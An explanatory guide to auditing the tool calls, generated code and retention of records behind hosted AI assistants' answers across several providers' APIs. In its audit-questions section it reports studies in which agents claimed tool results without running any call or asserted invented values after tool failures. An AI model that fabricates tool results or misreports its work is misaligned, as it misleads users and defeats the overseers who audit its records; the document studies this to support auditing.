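# Auditing the tool calls and generated code behind a hosted AI assistant's answer

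## How hosted tools work and what an audit asks

A hosted AI assistant is a language model that a company runs on its own servers and offers through an app or a programming interface (API). Before it answers, the assistant can search the web, read an uploaded file, or write a short program and have it run. The user usually sees only the final text. Auditing the answer means obtaining the record of those steps, checking the answer against it, and judging how far to trust the record.

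A hosted assistant's answer involves three parties. The provider is the company that runs the model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI. The developer is the person or firm that calls the provider's API, often to build a product on it. The end user asks the question and reads the answer. One company can fill two of these roles. For example, OpenAI is both the provider and the developer of ChatGPT.

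### The tool-use loop

A language model cannot open a web page or execute a program. It "never runs anything on its own", in the words of Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the Claude models. What the model can do is emit a tool call, a structured request that contains the name of a tool and the arguments to run it with. Other software then carries out the request. OpenAI's *Function calling* illustrates the sequence with a question about the weather in Paris:

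1. The developer sends the question together with a list of tools. Each entry gives the tool's name, what it does and which arguments it accepts. OpenAI inserts these definitions into the system message, the standing instructions in the model's input.
2. The model generates a tool call, in this case for a tool named `get_weather` with Paris as the location.
3. A program runs the tool with that argument.
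4. The output, 25 degrees Celsius, enters the model's context (the text from which the model generates whatever comes next). An identifier ties the output to the call.
5. The model generates either another tool call, which sends the process back to step 3, or the answer: it is 25°C in Paris today.

By default, the model's output determines how many times the loop runs, which can be zero. A developer can force or forbid a call, but merely switching a tool on doesn't guarantee that it runs. The answer also doesn't have to agree with the tool's output. The 25 degrees is just more text in the context, so the model could still write 22.

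### Hosted and client-side tools

Step 3 leaves open whose computer runs the tool, and for an audit almost everything depends on that.

With a client-side tool, the developer's own program runs the tool. In the example in Google's *Using Tools with Gemini API*, the model returns a request to look up the status of order 123. The developer's program queries the shop's database and sends the result back. The developer therefore has the input and the output, and can log them without the provider's help. The provider has only a partial view. Anthropic's model, for example, receives the tool's description and result but not the code that produced the result.

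A hosted tool runs on the provider's servers. Google gives the example question "What is the square root of the latest stock price of GOOG?" The model calls a search tool to find the price, then writes a Python program to calculate the square root. Google's servers run both the search and the program within a single API call, so the developer knows which price the search found and what the program did with it only from what Google chooses to return.

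Anthropic describes the same arrangement for its web search and code execution. One request may set off several searches or programs, each feeding its output back to the model, while the developer's application waits. This loop has an iteration limit, and if it reaches the limit before finishing, the API returns an unfinished turn that the developer must send back for completion. If the model requests a hosted tool and a client-side tool together, the reply can contain a hosted call that has no result yet, because Anthropic runs it only after the developer has supplied the client-side result. A call without an output therefore doesn't always mean the record is incomplete, since the call may not have run.

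xAI, whose documentation now calls the company SpaceXSI, divides the work in much the same way. According to its *Tools Overview*, web search, X post search and code execution run on the company's servers, while the API returns requests for custom functions to the developer.

Labels such as "built-in" do not reliably show who runs a tool, so an auditor has to ask where the tool ran, regardless of who designed it. Google lists Computer Use, which operates a web browser, among its built-in tools, but the developer's application executes it. Anthropic likewise publishes the definitions of a command-line tool and a text editor that developers run themselves.

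### What each party can see

The provider can record the calls, the generated code, the full outputs, the model's hidden reasoning and the logs of the machines involved, though it may not keep all of this. The developer has the call record (the calls, code, outputs and errors that the API returns for one answer) and their own logs of any client-side tools. The end user has whatever the app displays, which may be only the answer.

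*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), a paper on detecting invented tool results, uses the sentence "you have 3 emails from Alice about the deadline" to show how much an end user takes on trust. The sentence implies that the assistant called the email service, that the service returned three messages, and that "about the deadline" describes them fairly. Any of these can be false while the others are true. If the developer's program made the lookup, the developer can check the first two claims in a log. The end user cannot check any of them from the sentence. Where the provider hosts the email tool, the developer can check little more than the end user can, except through what the API returns.

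### The four audit questions

In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works on recording what AI agents do, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that checking the final answer is not enough, even when it is right. They distinguish between what happened during a run, what influenced the outcome, and what evidence supports it. For example, a search result can influence an answer without supporting it, and a false item in an assistant's memory can cause an action without justifying it. These distinctions lead to four questions about a single answer from a hosted assistant.

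| Question | In the stock-price example | What helps to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| What ran? | Did a search and a program run, and with what query and code? | The tool calls and the generated code |
| What did it return? | Which price came back, and which number did the program produce? | The outputs, including error messages |
| Does the answer follow? | Is the stated number the square root of the price that came back? | A comparison of question, code, outputs and answer |
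| Why did the model choose it? | Why this search query, and why a program at all? | Evidence about the model itself, beyond the call record |

The first two questions are factual, and a complete and accurate call record is enough to answer them. The third requires a judgement, though often an easy one, since anyone who has the price can redo the square root. The fourth can't be answered from the call record alone, because the record contains the request the model emitted but not what caused it. The reasoning that preceded the request is largely hidden, and even a visible account of it may be wrong.

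The first three questions still matter when the answer is plainly correct, because a correct answer doesn't show what ran. OpenAI's *Assistants API Overview (Python SDK)* gives the equation 3x + 11 = 14 to a maths tutor built on GPT-4o, which replies that x = 1. The tutor's list of tools is empty, so no program ran. OpenAI's *Assistants Code Interpreter* uses the same equation for a tutor that has a Python interpreter and an instruction to write and run code for maths questions. A correct reply would again be x = 1, so someone who sees only that reply cannot tell which tutor wrote it or whether any code ran.

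Suppose a program did run. It may have returned 1, or it may have crashed, after which the model solved the equation in text. Or the model may have miscopied the equation into its code as 3x + 11 = 17, received 2, and written 1 anyway. The user sees the same correct answer in all three cases, but the answer follows from the tool's output only in the first. Even in the first case, the program might have computed 14 − 11 − 2, a wrong method that happens to give 1 here but would fail on the next equation.

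Such mismatches occur in tests. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) re-scored 33,583 recorded runs of 13 agents that used simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. The agents reported tool results without executing any call in 0 to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. The upper figure is a poor guide to current hosted assistants because the models were mostly older ones, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and much of the effect came from the test software. When a model wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same output, the software accepted the answer and never ran the call.

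Two of Gurram's other results depend less on that quirk. Three people labelled 100 of the runs as correct or incorrect, using a description of each task rather than the true values. In eight cases, the majority accepted a plausible answer from an agent that had executed no tool. In a separate experiment, Gurram replaced one argument in an agent's first call with a wrong but valid one, such as Manchester instead of London. The share of answers that were wrong according to the simulator's true values rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. A panel of three language models, which compared the answers with the task descriptions, found a rise of 2.5 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero.

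Error messages belong in the record for a similar reason. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports that agents whose tool had failed asserted a value they did not have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10 to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response declared the failure, and agents that received an explicit notice reported the failure honestly. An auditor who sees a confident figure in the answer therefore needs the text the tool returned, to check whether it marked the call as failed.

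### The Assistants API and its run steps

Developers were asking for this kind of record soon after hosted code execution became available. OpenAI's Assistants API, introduced in 2023, let developers set up an assistant with a hosted Python interpreter. A "thread" held the conversation, and a "run" was one pass of the assistant over it. Each run consisted of "run steps", which OpenAI's *Assistants API deep dive* divides into message creation and tool calls. OpenAI's technical reference, *Steps*, specifies that the interpreter's tool-call step had one field for the code and another for its outputs.

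In OpenAI's walkthrough, the tutor has the interpreter and is asked to generate the first 20 Fibonacci numbers with code. Its reply message contains only the numbers. The Python function behind them appears in the run steps, which have to be requested separately.

Many developers never made that separate request. In the forum thread *How to get the executed Python code from code interpreter?*, one developer had asked for a drawing of a circle and could see the code in OpenAI's web playground, but couldn't find it in the API's messages. Another participant had the same trouble until someone pointed to the run steps. In *How to view the Python code executed by OpenAI Assistants Code interpreter?* (2024), a thread on Microsoft's support site, a developer wanted the code to verify the answer. The replies suggested asking the assistant to show it or reading the messages, but neither can replace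 the record of what ran. An assistant asked for its code generates new text, which may not match the program it executed.

Even the run steps could omit a program's output. A developer in *Assistant API code_interpreter output not populated* found the Fibonacci code in the step beside an empty list of outputs, although the assistant had given the right numbers. Another participant did get an output, from a program written to print its result. A third recalled that outputs had appeared until early June 2024 and wondered whether OpenAI was now hiding them for security reasons. The list is also empty in OpenAI's own walkthrough, but the sample step in its interpreter guide shows a logged output of 4 for a program that adds 2 and 2 without printing anything. Where the list is empty, developers can see the code that ran but not what it returned. They can run the code again on their own machines,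 and a Fibonacci function will return the same numbers. But a program that depends on the date, random numbers or a file that has since changed may give a different result from the one the model received.

Microsoft, which offered the same API through its Azure cloud, made a stronger claim for the feature. According to its *Getting started with Azure OpenAI Assistants (Preview)*, a developer can see how the assistant arrives at its answer by looking through the run steps. The run steps do show the sequence of calls, but not why the model made them.

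OpenAI's *Assistants migration guide* confirms that the company shut down the Assistants API on August 26, 2026, and directs developers to its successor, the Responses API. Many people had looked for tool calls in threads, but the guide explains that threads could store only messages. The conversations that replace them also store tool calls and tool outputs, and run steps have become "items" in the same stream as the text. The shutdown surprised some developers. In *Recovering an Assistant's instructions after the Assistants API shutdown* (2026), one reports that every request for an old assistant's configuration now returns a "not found" error. Two others recovered theirs from logs of their own API traffic.

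## Getting the record of calls and code from the provider

OpenAI's Responses API returns the call record in the same reply as the answer. The reply contains a list named `output`, in which the answer is one item and each hosted tool call is another. Developers no longer have to fetch run steps separately, but they have to read more of the reply than the answer and, for some tools, ask for the outputs in the request. Anthropic, Google and xAI use similar lists with different names and defaults.

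### OpenAI's code tools

When the model runs a Python program, the list contains an item of type `code_interpreter_call`. OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the technical reference for these requests, describes separate fields in this item for the code and its outputs. The reply normally includes the code, but to get the outputs, the developer has to add `code_interpreter_call.outputs` to the request's `include` parameter.

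Suppose the maths tutor from the previous section receives 3x + 11 = 14, and the request asks for the outputs. The reply might contain the following, shortened here, with OpenAI's field names and invented values:

```json
"output": [
  {
    "type": "code_interpreter_call",
    "id": "ci_01",
    "status": "completed",
    "container_id": "cntr_01",
    "code": "x = (14 - 11) / 3\nprint(x)",
    "outputs": [{"type": "logs", "logs": "1.0\n"}]
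  },
  {
    "type": "message",
    "role": "assistant",
    "content": [{"type": "output_text", "text": "x = 1"}]
  }
]
```

- `code` is the program. Here it subtracts 11 from 14 and divides by 3, so the model copied the equation correctly.
- `outputs` is what the program returned, either as text logs or as links to images. Without `include`, this field would be null, and the developer couldn't tell whether the program had returned 1.0 or crashed.
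- `container_id` identifies the virtual machine that ran the program. The developer needs it to download any files the program made, and has to do so before the machine expires.
- `status` can be `completed`, `incomplete` or `failed`, among other values. OpenAI doesn't define what counts as a failure, and a program that raises a Python error might still be a completed call, so it is worth looking for error messages in the logs too.
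- The `message` item is the answer that the end user sees.

OpenAI's models can also run shell commands, the typed commands that operate a computer without a graphical interface. The record of these is more precise: a `shell_call` item lists the commands, and a `shell_call_output` item separates ordinary output from error messages. The output item also gives the exit code (a number that normally signals success or failure) or shows that the commands ran out of time. OpenAI's list of `include` values has none for shell output. A call can limit how many characters the API captures, so the end of a long output may be missing.

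The record is harder to read when one program calls other tools. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes a feature in which the model writes JavaScript that OpenAI runs, and the JavaScript requests the data it needs. In OpenAI's example, a program looks up a product's stock and demand, receives 42 and 31, and calculates a shortage of zero. The reply has a `program` item with the JavaScript, a separate item for each lookup, and a `program_output` item with the result. These items are all in one flat list, so an auditor has to match each lookup's `caller_id` to the program's `call_id`.

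That matching is useful because the program can filter or combine data before the model receives any of it. In the example, the program passes on both original figures and the shortage. If it had passed on only the shortage, the model would not have received the 42 or the 31, and the JavaScript alone could have caused an error in the zero.

### OpenAI's web and file search

A web search produces a `web_search_call` item, whose `action` field takes one of three forms:

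- `search` is a query to the search engine. OpenAI's guide to web search warns that the query text is usually there, but not always.
- `open_page` gives the address of a page that the model opened.
- `find_in_page` gives the address of a page and the text that the model looked for on it. It has no field for whether the text was there.

Only reasoning models, which generate hidden intermediate text before they answer, can open pages or search within them. For other models, the record of a web search contains at most a query and, if the developer asks for them, the sources.

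The `include` value `web_search_call.action.sources` adds the addresses of all the pages the model consulted, often more than the answer cites. Some entries are live data feeds with labels such as `oai-finance` or `oai-weather`. An auditor can see from such a label that a figure may have come from a feed, but can't look up the figure there.

These records don't include the text of the pages the model read. In the stock-price example, the record might contain the query and the address of a finance page, but not the price on that page when the model read it. An auditor who opens the page an hour later will find a newer price. Even if a page hasn't changed since the answer, the model may have read less of it than the auditor sees, or an older version, because developers can set how much of the search results the model receives and can restrict the tool to cached or indexed copies.

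The `include` list also accepts `web_search_call.results`, which may fill this gap, but OpenAI doesn't document that it returns the text. OpenAI's reference lists the value without a description, and the search guide explains it only for image results. A developer can try it on a text search to see what it returns.

File search is much easier to audit. It searches documents that the developer has uploaded, and its `file_search_call` item contains the queries by default. If the `include` list contains `file_search_call.results`, the item also gives each file's name, a relevance score between 0 and 1, and the retrieved passage.

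A developer who wants the fullest record of all three tools would therefore add this to the request:

```json
"include": [
  "code_interpreter_call.outputs",
  "web_search_call.action.sources",
  "file_search_call.results"
]
```

### Anthropic

Anthropic's API returns an answer as a list of content blocks. A hosted call is a `server_tool_use` block with an identifier, the tool's name and its input. A result block with the same identifier follows it. The API includes both blocks by default.

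The names inside these blocks depend on the version of the tool, which the developer selects by date in the request. In the August 2025 version of the code execution tool, a call named `bash_code_execution` contains a shell command. Its result, a `bash_code_execution_tool_result` block, contains the output (`stdout`), the error messages (`stderr`) and a `return_code`. The May 2025 version ran only Python and used the name `code_execution`. Later versions may use different names, so looking up the names for the version in the request is safer than searching old logs for one fixed label.

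The August 2025 version also lets the model create and edit files, and these operations appear in separate blocks. The command that runs a program may then be as short as `python solve.py`, with the program itself in the earlier block that created the file, so an auditor who collects only the commands would miss the code.

For a web search, the `server_tool_use` block contains the query. The result block lists each page's title and address, but the page text is encrypted. The developer can send the encrypted text back to Anthropic but cannot read it.

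### Google

Google also provides a record of the program without a special setting. According to Google's *Code execution*, in a reply from the company's `generateContent` API, the part named `executable_code` contains the program and the part named `code_execution_result` contains what the program returned. (In some programming languages, the names are `executableCode` and `codeExecutionResult`.) In Google's sample data, a program and its result have the same `id`, and the result has an `output` and an `outcome`, which is `OUTCOME_OK`.

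Google's example asks for the sum of the first 50 prime numbers. The reply contains, in order, the model's plan, the Python program, the program's output and a closing sentence that gives the sum as 5117. The program prints all 50 primes as well as the total, so an auditor can easily check the result instead of having only the code and a single number to work from.

If a program fails, the model may write a new one, up to five times, so it can write several programs for one answer. Google doesn't specify whether every failed attempt appears in the reply. If several attempts appear, their outcomes show which one succeeded.

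Google's newer Interactions API uses different field names. It returns the reply as a list of steps, and the relevant ones are named `code_execution_call` and `code_execution_result`. Logging software that looks for `executable_code` will miss the program in these replies. A copy of Google's documentation from June 2026, kept by the website Tech Dev Notes, describes `generateContent` as the previous API and recommends the Interactions API.

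As of 2025, `generateContent` returned a `groundingMetadata` block for answers based on Google Search. The block contained the search queries and the title and address of each source, but not the text of the pages.

### xAI

xAI lists the calls by default and leaves out what they returned, because, according to xAI's *Streaming & Synchronous Requests*, the outputs can be large. Developers can ask for them with an `include` parameter like OpenAI's. The values depend on which of two interfaces the developer uses. In xAI's own software library (the xAI SDK), the value for program output is `code_execution_call_output`. In xAI's version of the Responses API, which works with OpenAI's software library, it is the same `code_interpreter_call.outputs` that OpenAI uses.

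The records a developer can get depend on the interface. The xAI SDK has an `include` value for the output of X search, the tool that searches posts on the social network X, but xAI's list of `include` values for the Responses API has none. For web search, the SDK offers the output through `web_search_call_output`, while the Responses API offers only the list of sources.

The SDK and the Responses API also list calls differently. In the SDK, `response.tool_calls` gives the name and arguments of every call the model attempted, whether or not it succeeded. An auditor can use the names to tell a keyword search of X (`x_keyword_search`) from a search for a user (`x_user_search`). In the Responses API, an X search appears as a `custom_tool_call` whose identifier begins with `xs_`. OpenAI uses that type for tools that the developer's own program runs, so software written for OpenAI's records could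 log an X search as a client-side call even though xAI ran it.

A second page of xAI's documentation, *Tool Usage Details*, contradicts the first. Its note on streaming states that "server-side tool call outputs are not returned in the API response". Both pages list October 10, 2026 as their last update. The note may describe only the default, or it may predate the option to return outputs. The first page is more convincing because it lists exact values for each tool and includes a sample request. A developer can check by sending that request, which asks for the 100th Fibonacci number with `code_execution_call_output` switched on, and looking for the output in the reply.

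### Calls to remote MCP servers

Some hosted tool calls leave the provider's servers. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect a model to outside tools. A remote MCP server is a program, often run by a third party, that offers such tools over the internet. The model writes the tool call, the provider passes it to the MCP server, and the server returns the output to the provider. Unless the developer runs the MCP server, neither end of this exchange is on the developer's machines.

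OpenAI returns two main kinds of item for these calls, and neither needs an `include` value. An `mcp_list_tools` item lists the tools the server offered, their descriptions and the inputs they accept. An `mcp_call` item gives the server name, the tool name, the arguments, and the output or error. The error field distinguishes protocol errors, failed web requests and failures of the tool itself. If the developer has required approval for a tool, an `mcp_approval_request` item also shows the arguments the model proposed before the call ran.

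If the assistant had used an MCP server to find the emails behind the earlier sentence "you have 3 emails from Alice about the deadline", the `mcp_call` item would show what the model searched for and the text the server returned. It wouldn't show how the server searched the mailbox, whether it left out older messages, or whether it called other services. If the server returned only three of five matching messages, the record would accurately show those three and omit the other two.

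The tool descriptions need similar caution, because the server's operator supplies them. For example, a server can mark a tool as read-only, and OpenAI lets developers use that mark to decide which tools need approval. But the mark is the operator's claim about what the tool does.

Developers who run the MCP server themselves have their own logs, as with a client-side tool, and can compare the provider's record with them.

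xAI always returns MCP outputs in its Responses API, while in the xAI SDK the developer has to request them with `mcp_call_output`. Anthropic's connector for MCP servers, as of 2025, returned an `mcp_tool_use` block with the tool, the server's name and the input, followed by an `mcp_tool_result` block with the output and a mark for errors.

### Comparison of the four providers

In the table, "default" means the API returns the item without a special setting, and "on request" means the developer has to name it in `include`. Anthropic's row and Google's two search entries describe those APIs as of 2025.

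| Provider | Code | Code output | Search query | Result text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Responses API) | Default | On request | Default, though sometimes missing | Web pages: absent (addresses on request). Uploaded files: on request |
| Anthropic | Default | Default | Default | Absent in readable form (encrypted) |
| Google | Default | Default | Default | Absent (titles and addresses by default) |
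| xAI | Default | On request, though one xAI page denies it | Default | xAI SDK: search output on request. Responses API: absent for web pages (addresses on request) |

All four providers supply the code and the queries by default. They differ more in which outputs they supply, and the text of web pages is the weakest part of the record. A calculation is therefore usually easier to audit than a claim that the assistant found on the web.

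### How records get lost by accident

A developer can lose part of the record without noticing, because the answer looks the same whether or not the rest is saved. The simplest way to lose it is to save only the answer. OpenAI's software library has a shortcut, `response.output_text`, that returns the answer as plain text, and many of OpenAI's sample programs print only that. Google and xAI have similar shortcuts. A product that stores only this text discards any record of calls and code that the provider sent with it.

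Leaving out the `include` value is almost as easy. The sample requests in OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* don't set it, so a developer who copies them gets the code without the results. A developer in the forum thread *Images show up in the Logs dashboard but not in the response* posted an API response like this, with a complete program in the `code` field and null under `outputs`.

The API returns null for the outputs when the developer hasn't requested them, but OpenAI's reference also allows null when no outputs are available. Someone reading the log later can tell these cases apart only if it contains the request as well as the reply. A developer who notices the omission early may still be able to recover the outputs, because OpenAI stores responses by default for a time and the endpoint for fetching a stored response also accepts `include`.

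Outputs can also be lost in streaming mode, where the API sends the reply as a series of small events while the model is still working. In the forum thread *BUG*, a developer reported that the results of programs didn't arrive in any event. Another participant suggested the `include` value, which solved the problem. The thread's event log also shows that `response.code_interpreter_call.completed` contains neither the code nor the output, so software that saves only that event will miss both. The output arrives in the next event, `response.output_item.done`.

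The program in that log generated five random numbers, so a rerun could not have replaced the missing output.

The answer can also lack a reference to a file that the program created. When a program makes a chart or a document, OpenAI normally attaches a reference to the file to the answer. The developer in the same thread found that this reference was usually missing with o4-mini, an older reasoning model, even though the program had saved the file. Another participant said that OpenAI attaches the reference only if the model's answer includes a link to the file in the right format, beginning with `sandbox:`. Instructing the model to use that format fixed the problem for the first developer, but a third participant couldn't reproduce the behaviour consistently. It is more reliable to take the `container_id` from the call and ask OpenAI for a list of the files on that machine, before the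 machine expires after 20 minutes without use.

In all of these cases the developer could have obtained the record by changing the request or the logging software. That wasn't possible in the case described in *Responses API*, a report posted on OpenAI's developer forum by March 2026. The developer was using background mode, which lets a developer send a request, disconnect and collect the reply later. The developer had GPT-5.2 run a program that printed a fixed string, once in background mode and once in the ordinary way, with the correct `include` value both times. The ordinary reply contained the string, but the background reply had the status "completed" and an empty list of outputs, even though the developer had repeated the `include` value when collecting it.

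The developer asked OpenAI whether this was a bug or an intended limit, but nobody from the company had replied in the thread by March 5. It isn't clear whether OpenAI has fixed it since. OpenAI's September 2026 reference mentions no exception for background mode, but that doesn't show the bug is gone, because the reference may describe only the intended behaviour.

This fault matters because OpenAI recommends background mode for research that takes several minutes, and the answers from such long runs have the most steps to audit. The report includes the full test script, so developers who depend on background mode can run it on their current model. If the list of outputs still comes back empty, they can send the requests that need an audit without background mode.

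## Keeping the record and showing it to end users

A developer who has received the call record still has to save it, because most of the providers' own copies expire within weeks. An end user may dispute a figure months after the answer, and by then the developer's copy may be the only one.

### What to save with each answer

The safest practice is to store the complete request and the complete reply before any software has picked out parts of them.

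| What to save | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| The request, with system instructions, earlier turns and any `include` values | To know what the model was asked, and whether an empty output field means only that nobody requested the output |
| The model's name, as requested and as returned | A general name may later point to a newer version |
| Tool versions and settings | The developer may have limited a search to certain websites |
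| Calls, code, outputs and errors | To establish what ran and what it returned |
| Input files, each with a hash | To confirm that a file is the one the program read |
| Files the program created | They disappear with the machine that ran it |
| Times of the request and the reply | To match a stock price, for example, to the moment of the search |

A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. Changing even one digit in a spreadsheet changes its hash, so a matching hash is strong evidence that the file is the same. The log that contains the hash needs separate protection against alteration.

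Hashes can differ without tampering. According to Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, the company adds a signed label to model-produced images, video and audio when the developer downloads them. The label changes the file's hash, so the hash of a downloaded chart won't match one that the program calculated before the download. Anthropic doesn't sign text files, PDFs or office documents, and it stores uploaded files unchanged.

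Created files are also easy to miss because the API may not return all of them. In the current version of Anthropic's tool, each command gets its own output directory, and the API returns only the files at the top level of that directory. Files saved elsewhere stay on the machine, but the developer can reuse the machine and ask the model to copy them into an output directory.

A single request may not contain the whole conversation. With Google's Interactions API, a developer can continue a conversation by sending the identifier of the previous turn. Google's *Interactions API* explains that this carries over the earlier inputs and outputs but not the tools, system instructions or generation settings. Those three apply to one turn only, so the developer has to log them every turn. The initial reply also leaves out the user's input, which appears only in the copy Google stores, so a log of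 replies alone would lack the questions.

One answer can also take several replies, for example when Anthropic's model requests hosted code and a client-side tool together. A log that treats each reply as a separate event may then show a program and its result in different places, with nothing linking them. Giving all the replies for one answer a shared identifier avoids this.

Anthropic's *Web search tool* specifies that the API returns status code 200, which normally means success, even when a search fails. The error appears inside the reply, so monitoring software that records only the status code would log a success.

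The same tool has a setting that can remove part of the record before it reaches the developer. In newer versions, the model can write a program that runs the searches and filters the results, which Anthropic calls dynamic filtering. If the developer sets `response_inclusion` to `excluded`, the API drops the search calls and their results from the reply once the program has finished. This makes replies smaller, but the developer can't save the dropped calls and results. The default, `full`, keeps both in the reply.

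### How long the providers keep their copies

The providers keep data for several purposes, and developers can access only some of it. OpenAI, for example, distinguishes abuse monitoring logs, which it uses to enforce its policies, from application state, which some API features need to work. A stored response that the developer can fetch again is application state.

| Provider | Default storage in late 2026 |
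|---|---|
| OpenAI | Responses API: at least 30 days. Conversations: until deleted |
| Anthropic | Most models: no lasting storage of prompts and answers. Fable and Mythos models: 30 days |
| Google | Interactions API: 55 days for paying customers, 1 day for others. `generateContent`: depends on the project's age |
| xAI | 30 days |

If a project uses Modified Abuse Monitoring, which keeps most customer content out of OpenAI's abuse logs, OpenAI deletes background mode responses after roughly 10 minutes unless the request explicitly sets `store` to true. For the same project's requests outside background mode, OpenAI keeps responses for the standard period even without that setting.

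Anthropic's *API and data retention* states that the company doesn't retain conversation content by default, except for models that require it. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, in a copy from June 2026, says only that the company deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, with exceptions. The two statements are compatible if "not retained" allows for a short delay before deletion. Either way, a developer can't count on Anthropic to recover a lost reply. But for Claude Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic runs longer tasks, Anthropic normally keeps the transcripts until the developer deletes them.

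According to Google's *Logs and datasets*, `generateContent` stores requests by default only for projects created on or after October 26, 2026. In older projects, the developer has to switch logging on. Logs expire after 55 days unless the developer chooses a shorter period. To keep a log longer, the developer can export it or save it to a dataset, which doesn't expire.

Google doesn't log requests whose input contains a PDF, a video or a GIF. If an end user uploads a contract as a PDF and asks for the notice period, the developer can't rely on Google's log for a record of that answer, even if the answer is recent.

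The machines that run the code, which providers call containers, have their own time limits. OpenAI cannot recover a container's data once it has gone unused for 20 minutes. Only a snapshot of the container's metadata remains, so an auditor might learn that the container existed but not what was on it. OpenAI advises developers to store all data related to the tool on their own systems.

Anthropic's containers last much longer, expiring 30 days after creation, and a request that names an idle container restores it. The reply includes an `expires_at` time, but Anthropic warns that this is a shorter, rolling value, not the 30-day limit. A developer may therefore still be able to recover a file after `expires_at` has passed.

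### What zero data retention changes

Some customers, such as hospitals and banks, don't want the provider to keep their data at all. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that for customers with a zero-data-retention agreement, the company "does not retain their prompts or model responses after a request is processed".

The call record still arrives with the answer, so the developer can save as much as before. But OpenAI treats `store` as false for customers with this agreement, even if the request sets it to true. A developer who forgot to ask for a program's outputs therefore can't get them later from a stored response.

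The agreements also have gaps, and these matter for anyone who promises end users that nobody keeps their data:

- **Anthropic** excludes code execution, for which it keeps container data for up to 30 days. The API doesn't block the tool for these customers, so Anthropic treats its use as a choice to step outside the agreement. Dynamic filtering is outside it too, because it runs code. Newer versions of web search use dynamic filtering by default, and a developer can avoid it by setting `allowed_callers` to `["direct"]`.
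- **Google** stores prompts and output for 30 days whenever an answer uses Google Search, and Google's *Zero data retention in the Gemini Developer API* adds that developers cannot turn this off. Google uses the stored data to produce results and to debug its systems. The Interactions API also keeps its normal storage unless the request sets `store` to false.
- **xAI** applies the setting to a whole team. According to SpaceXSI's *Security*, it switches off the request logs that developers could otherwise review. The team must also delete its stored files before it can enable the setting, so anyone who may need those files for an audit should copy them first. Every reply has a header, `x-zero-data-retention`, that shows whether the setting was on.

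Even with an agreement in place, Anthropic may keep inputs and outputs for up to two years if its safety systems flag a conversation.

These agreements are harder to get for the most capable models. Anthropic requires 30-day retention for its Fable and Mythos models unless it expressly authorises an exception. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts this with a system that OpenAI was testing in August 2026. That system looks for misuse across related requests and sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal instead of the text. The customer can keep the data on its own infrastructure, or OpenAI can store it under encryption keys that the customer controls. Both companies designed these arrangements to detect misuse, so a developer who wants a usable call record still has to save one.

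### OpenTelemetry and the privacy cost of full logs

Developers who use several providers have to handle four sets of field names. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, offers a common format. It represents a piece of work as a trace, which consists of steps called spans. Each span has a start time, an end time and named attributes, and can belong to a larger span. Wang and colleagues list OpenTelemetry among the foundations for their account of agent traces.

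OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI, which were still under development in late 2025, define one kind of span for a request to a model and another, `execute_tool`, for running a tool. The attribute `gen_ai.request.model` records the model the developer requested, and `gen_ai.response.model` records the one that generated the response. `gen_ai.tool.name` records the tool's name, and `gen_ai.tool.call.id` links the execution to the model's tool call.

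These spans suit client-side tools best, because the developer's software can time them. In the stock-price example, that software can time the whole API call, but it has to reconstruct the search and the generated program from the reply, and may not have the duration of each.

Anthropic offers a trial feature that exports OpenTelemetry data to a service the developer chooses. Anthropic notes that, after delivery, that service's retention and access rules apply to the data. A developer with a zero-data-retention agreement could therefore end up with a long-lived copy at another company.

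By default, software that follows the OpenTelemetry conventions should leave prompts, answers, tool arguments and tool results out of its traces, because they may contain sensitive information. A standard trace may therefore show that a program ran for two seconds but not include its code. For an audit, the developer has to turn on content recording, or store the content separately and put a reference to it in the trace.

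A complete log can be very sensitive. If an assistant searched a mailbox to produce "you have 3 emails from Alice about the deadline", the log contains Alice's emails, and Alice may never have used the assistant. If the log omits the text of the emails, an auditor could confirm that a search ran but not that the emails were about the deadline.

Separate storage is usually the better compromise. The developer can keep the trace for a long time while restricting access to the content and deleting it sooner. If a hash of the content stays in the trace, an auditor can still check whether a file the end user has kept matches the deleted one. Hashes hide short or predictable text poorly, though, since anyone can hash every possible phone number and look for a match. Wang and colleagues list privacy-aware auditing as one of the field's open problems.

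### What end users see

In a third party's product, end users see only what the developer passes on, so even a well-kept record is useless to them unless the developer shares it.

The end user can't use the provider's stored copy instead. Google's *Data logging and sharing*, for example, describes the logs as private to the developer's project. An end user who wants to know what ran has to ask the company behind the product, preferably soon and with the exact time of the answer.

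Showing the steps takes some design work but no special access. Google describes the separate steps in its Interactions API as partly meant for display in a user interface. For a calculation, the product could put the code and its output behind a link below the answer. For a search, it could show the query and the pages. It should also show error messages, since an end user who sees only the last successful program won't know that earlier attempts failed.

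In the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini apps, the provider decides what to display. It may show only some of the recorded steps, so not seeing a step on the screen is weak evidence that nothing ran.

An employer may have access to a fuller history than the employee sees on screen. For organisations that use Claude, Anthropic stores transcripts of sessions run on employees' machines, including sessions in its programming tool, Claude Code, for six years by default. Organisations can obtain these transcripts through a separate interface, the Compliance API.

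### What the EU AI Act requires

Four articles of the European Union's AI Act deal with logs and explanations, but none entitles an end user to see tool calls. They concern high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, and normally don't cover a general question to a chat assistant.

The Act also uses "provider" differently, to mean whoever develops an AI system and puts it on the market under their own name. A firm that builds a recruitment product on Anthropic's API could therefore be the provider of that product, and the employer that uses it is the "deployer".

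Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. The events have to help identify risks and monitor how the system operates, but the article doesn't mention tool calls or generated code. Article 19 requires the Act's providers to keep these logs for at least six months, as far as the logs are under their control, and Article 26 puts a similar duty on deployers. Six months is much longer than the default storage of API responses in the table above, so a firm with these duties can't rely on OpenAI's or Google's default storage to keep its logs.

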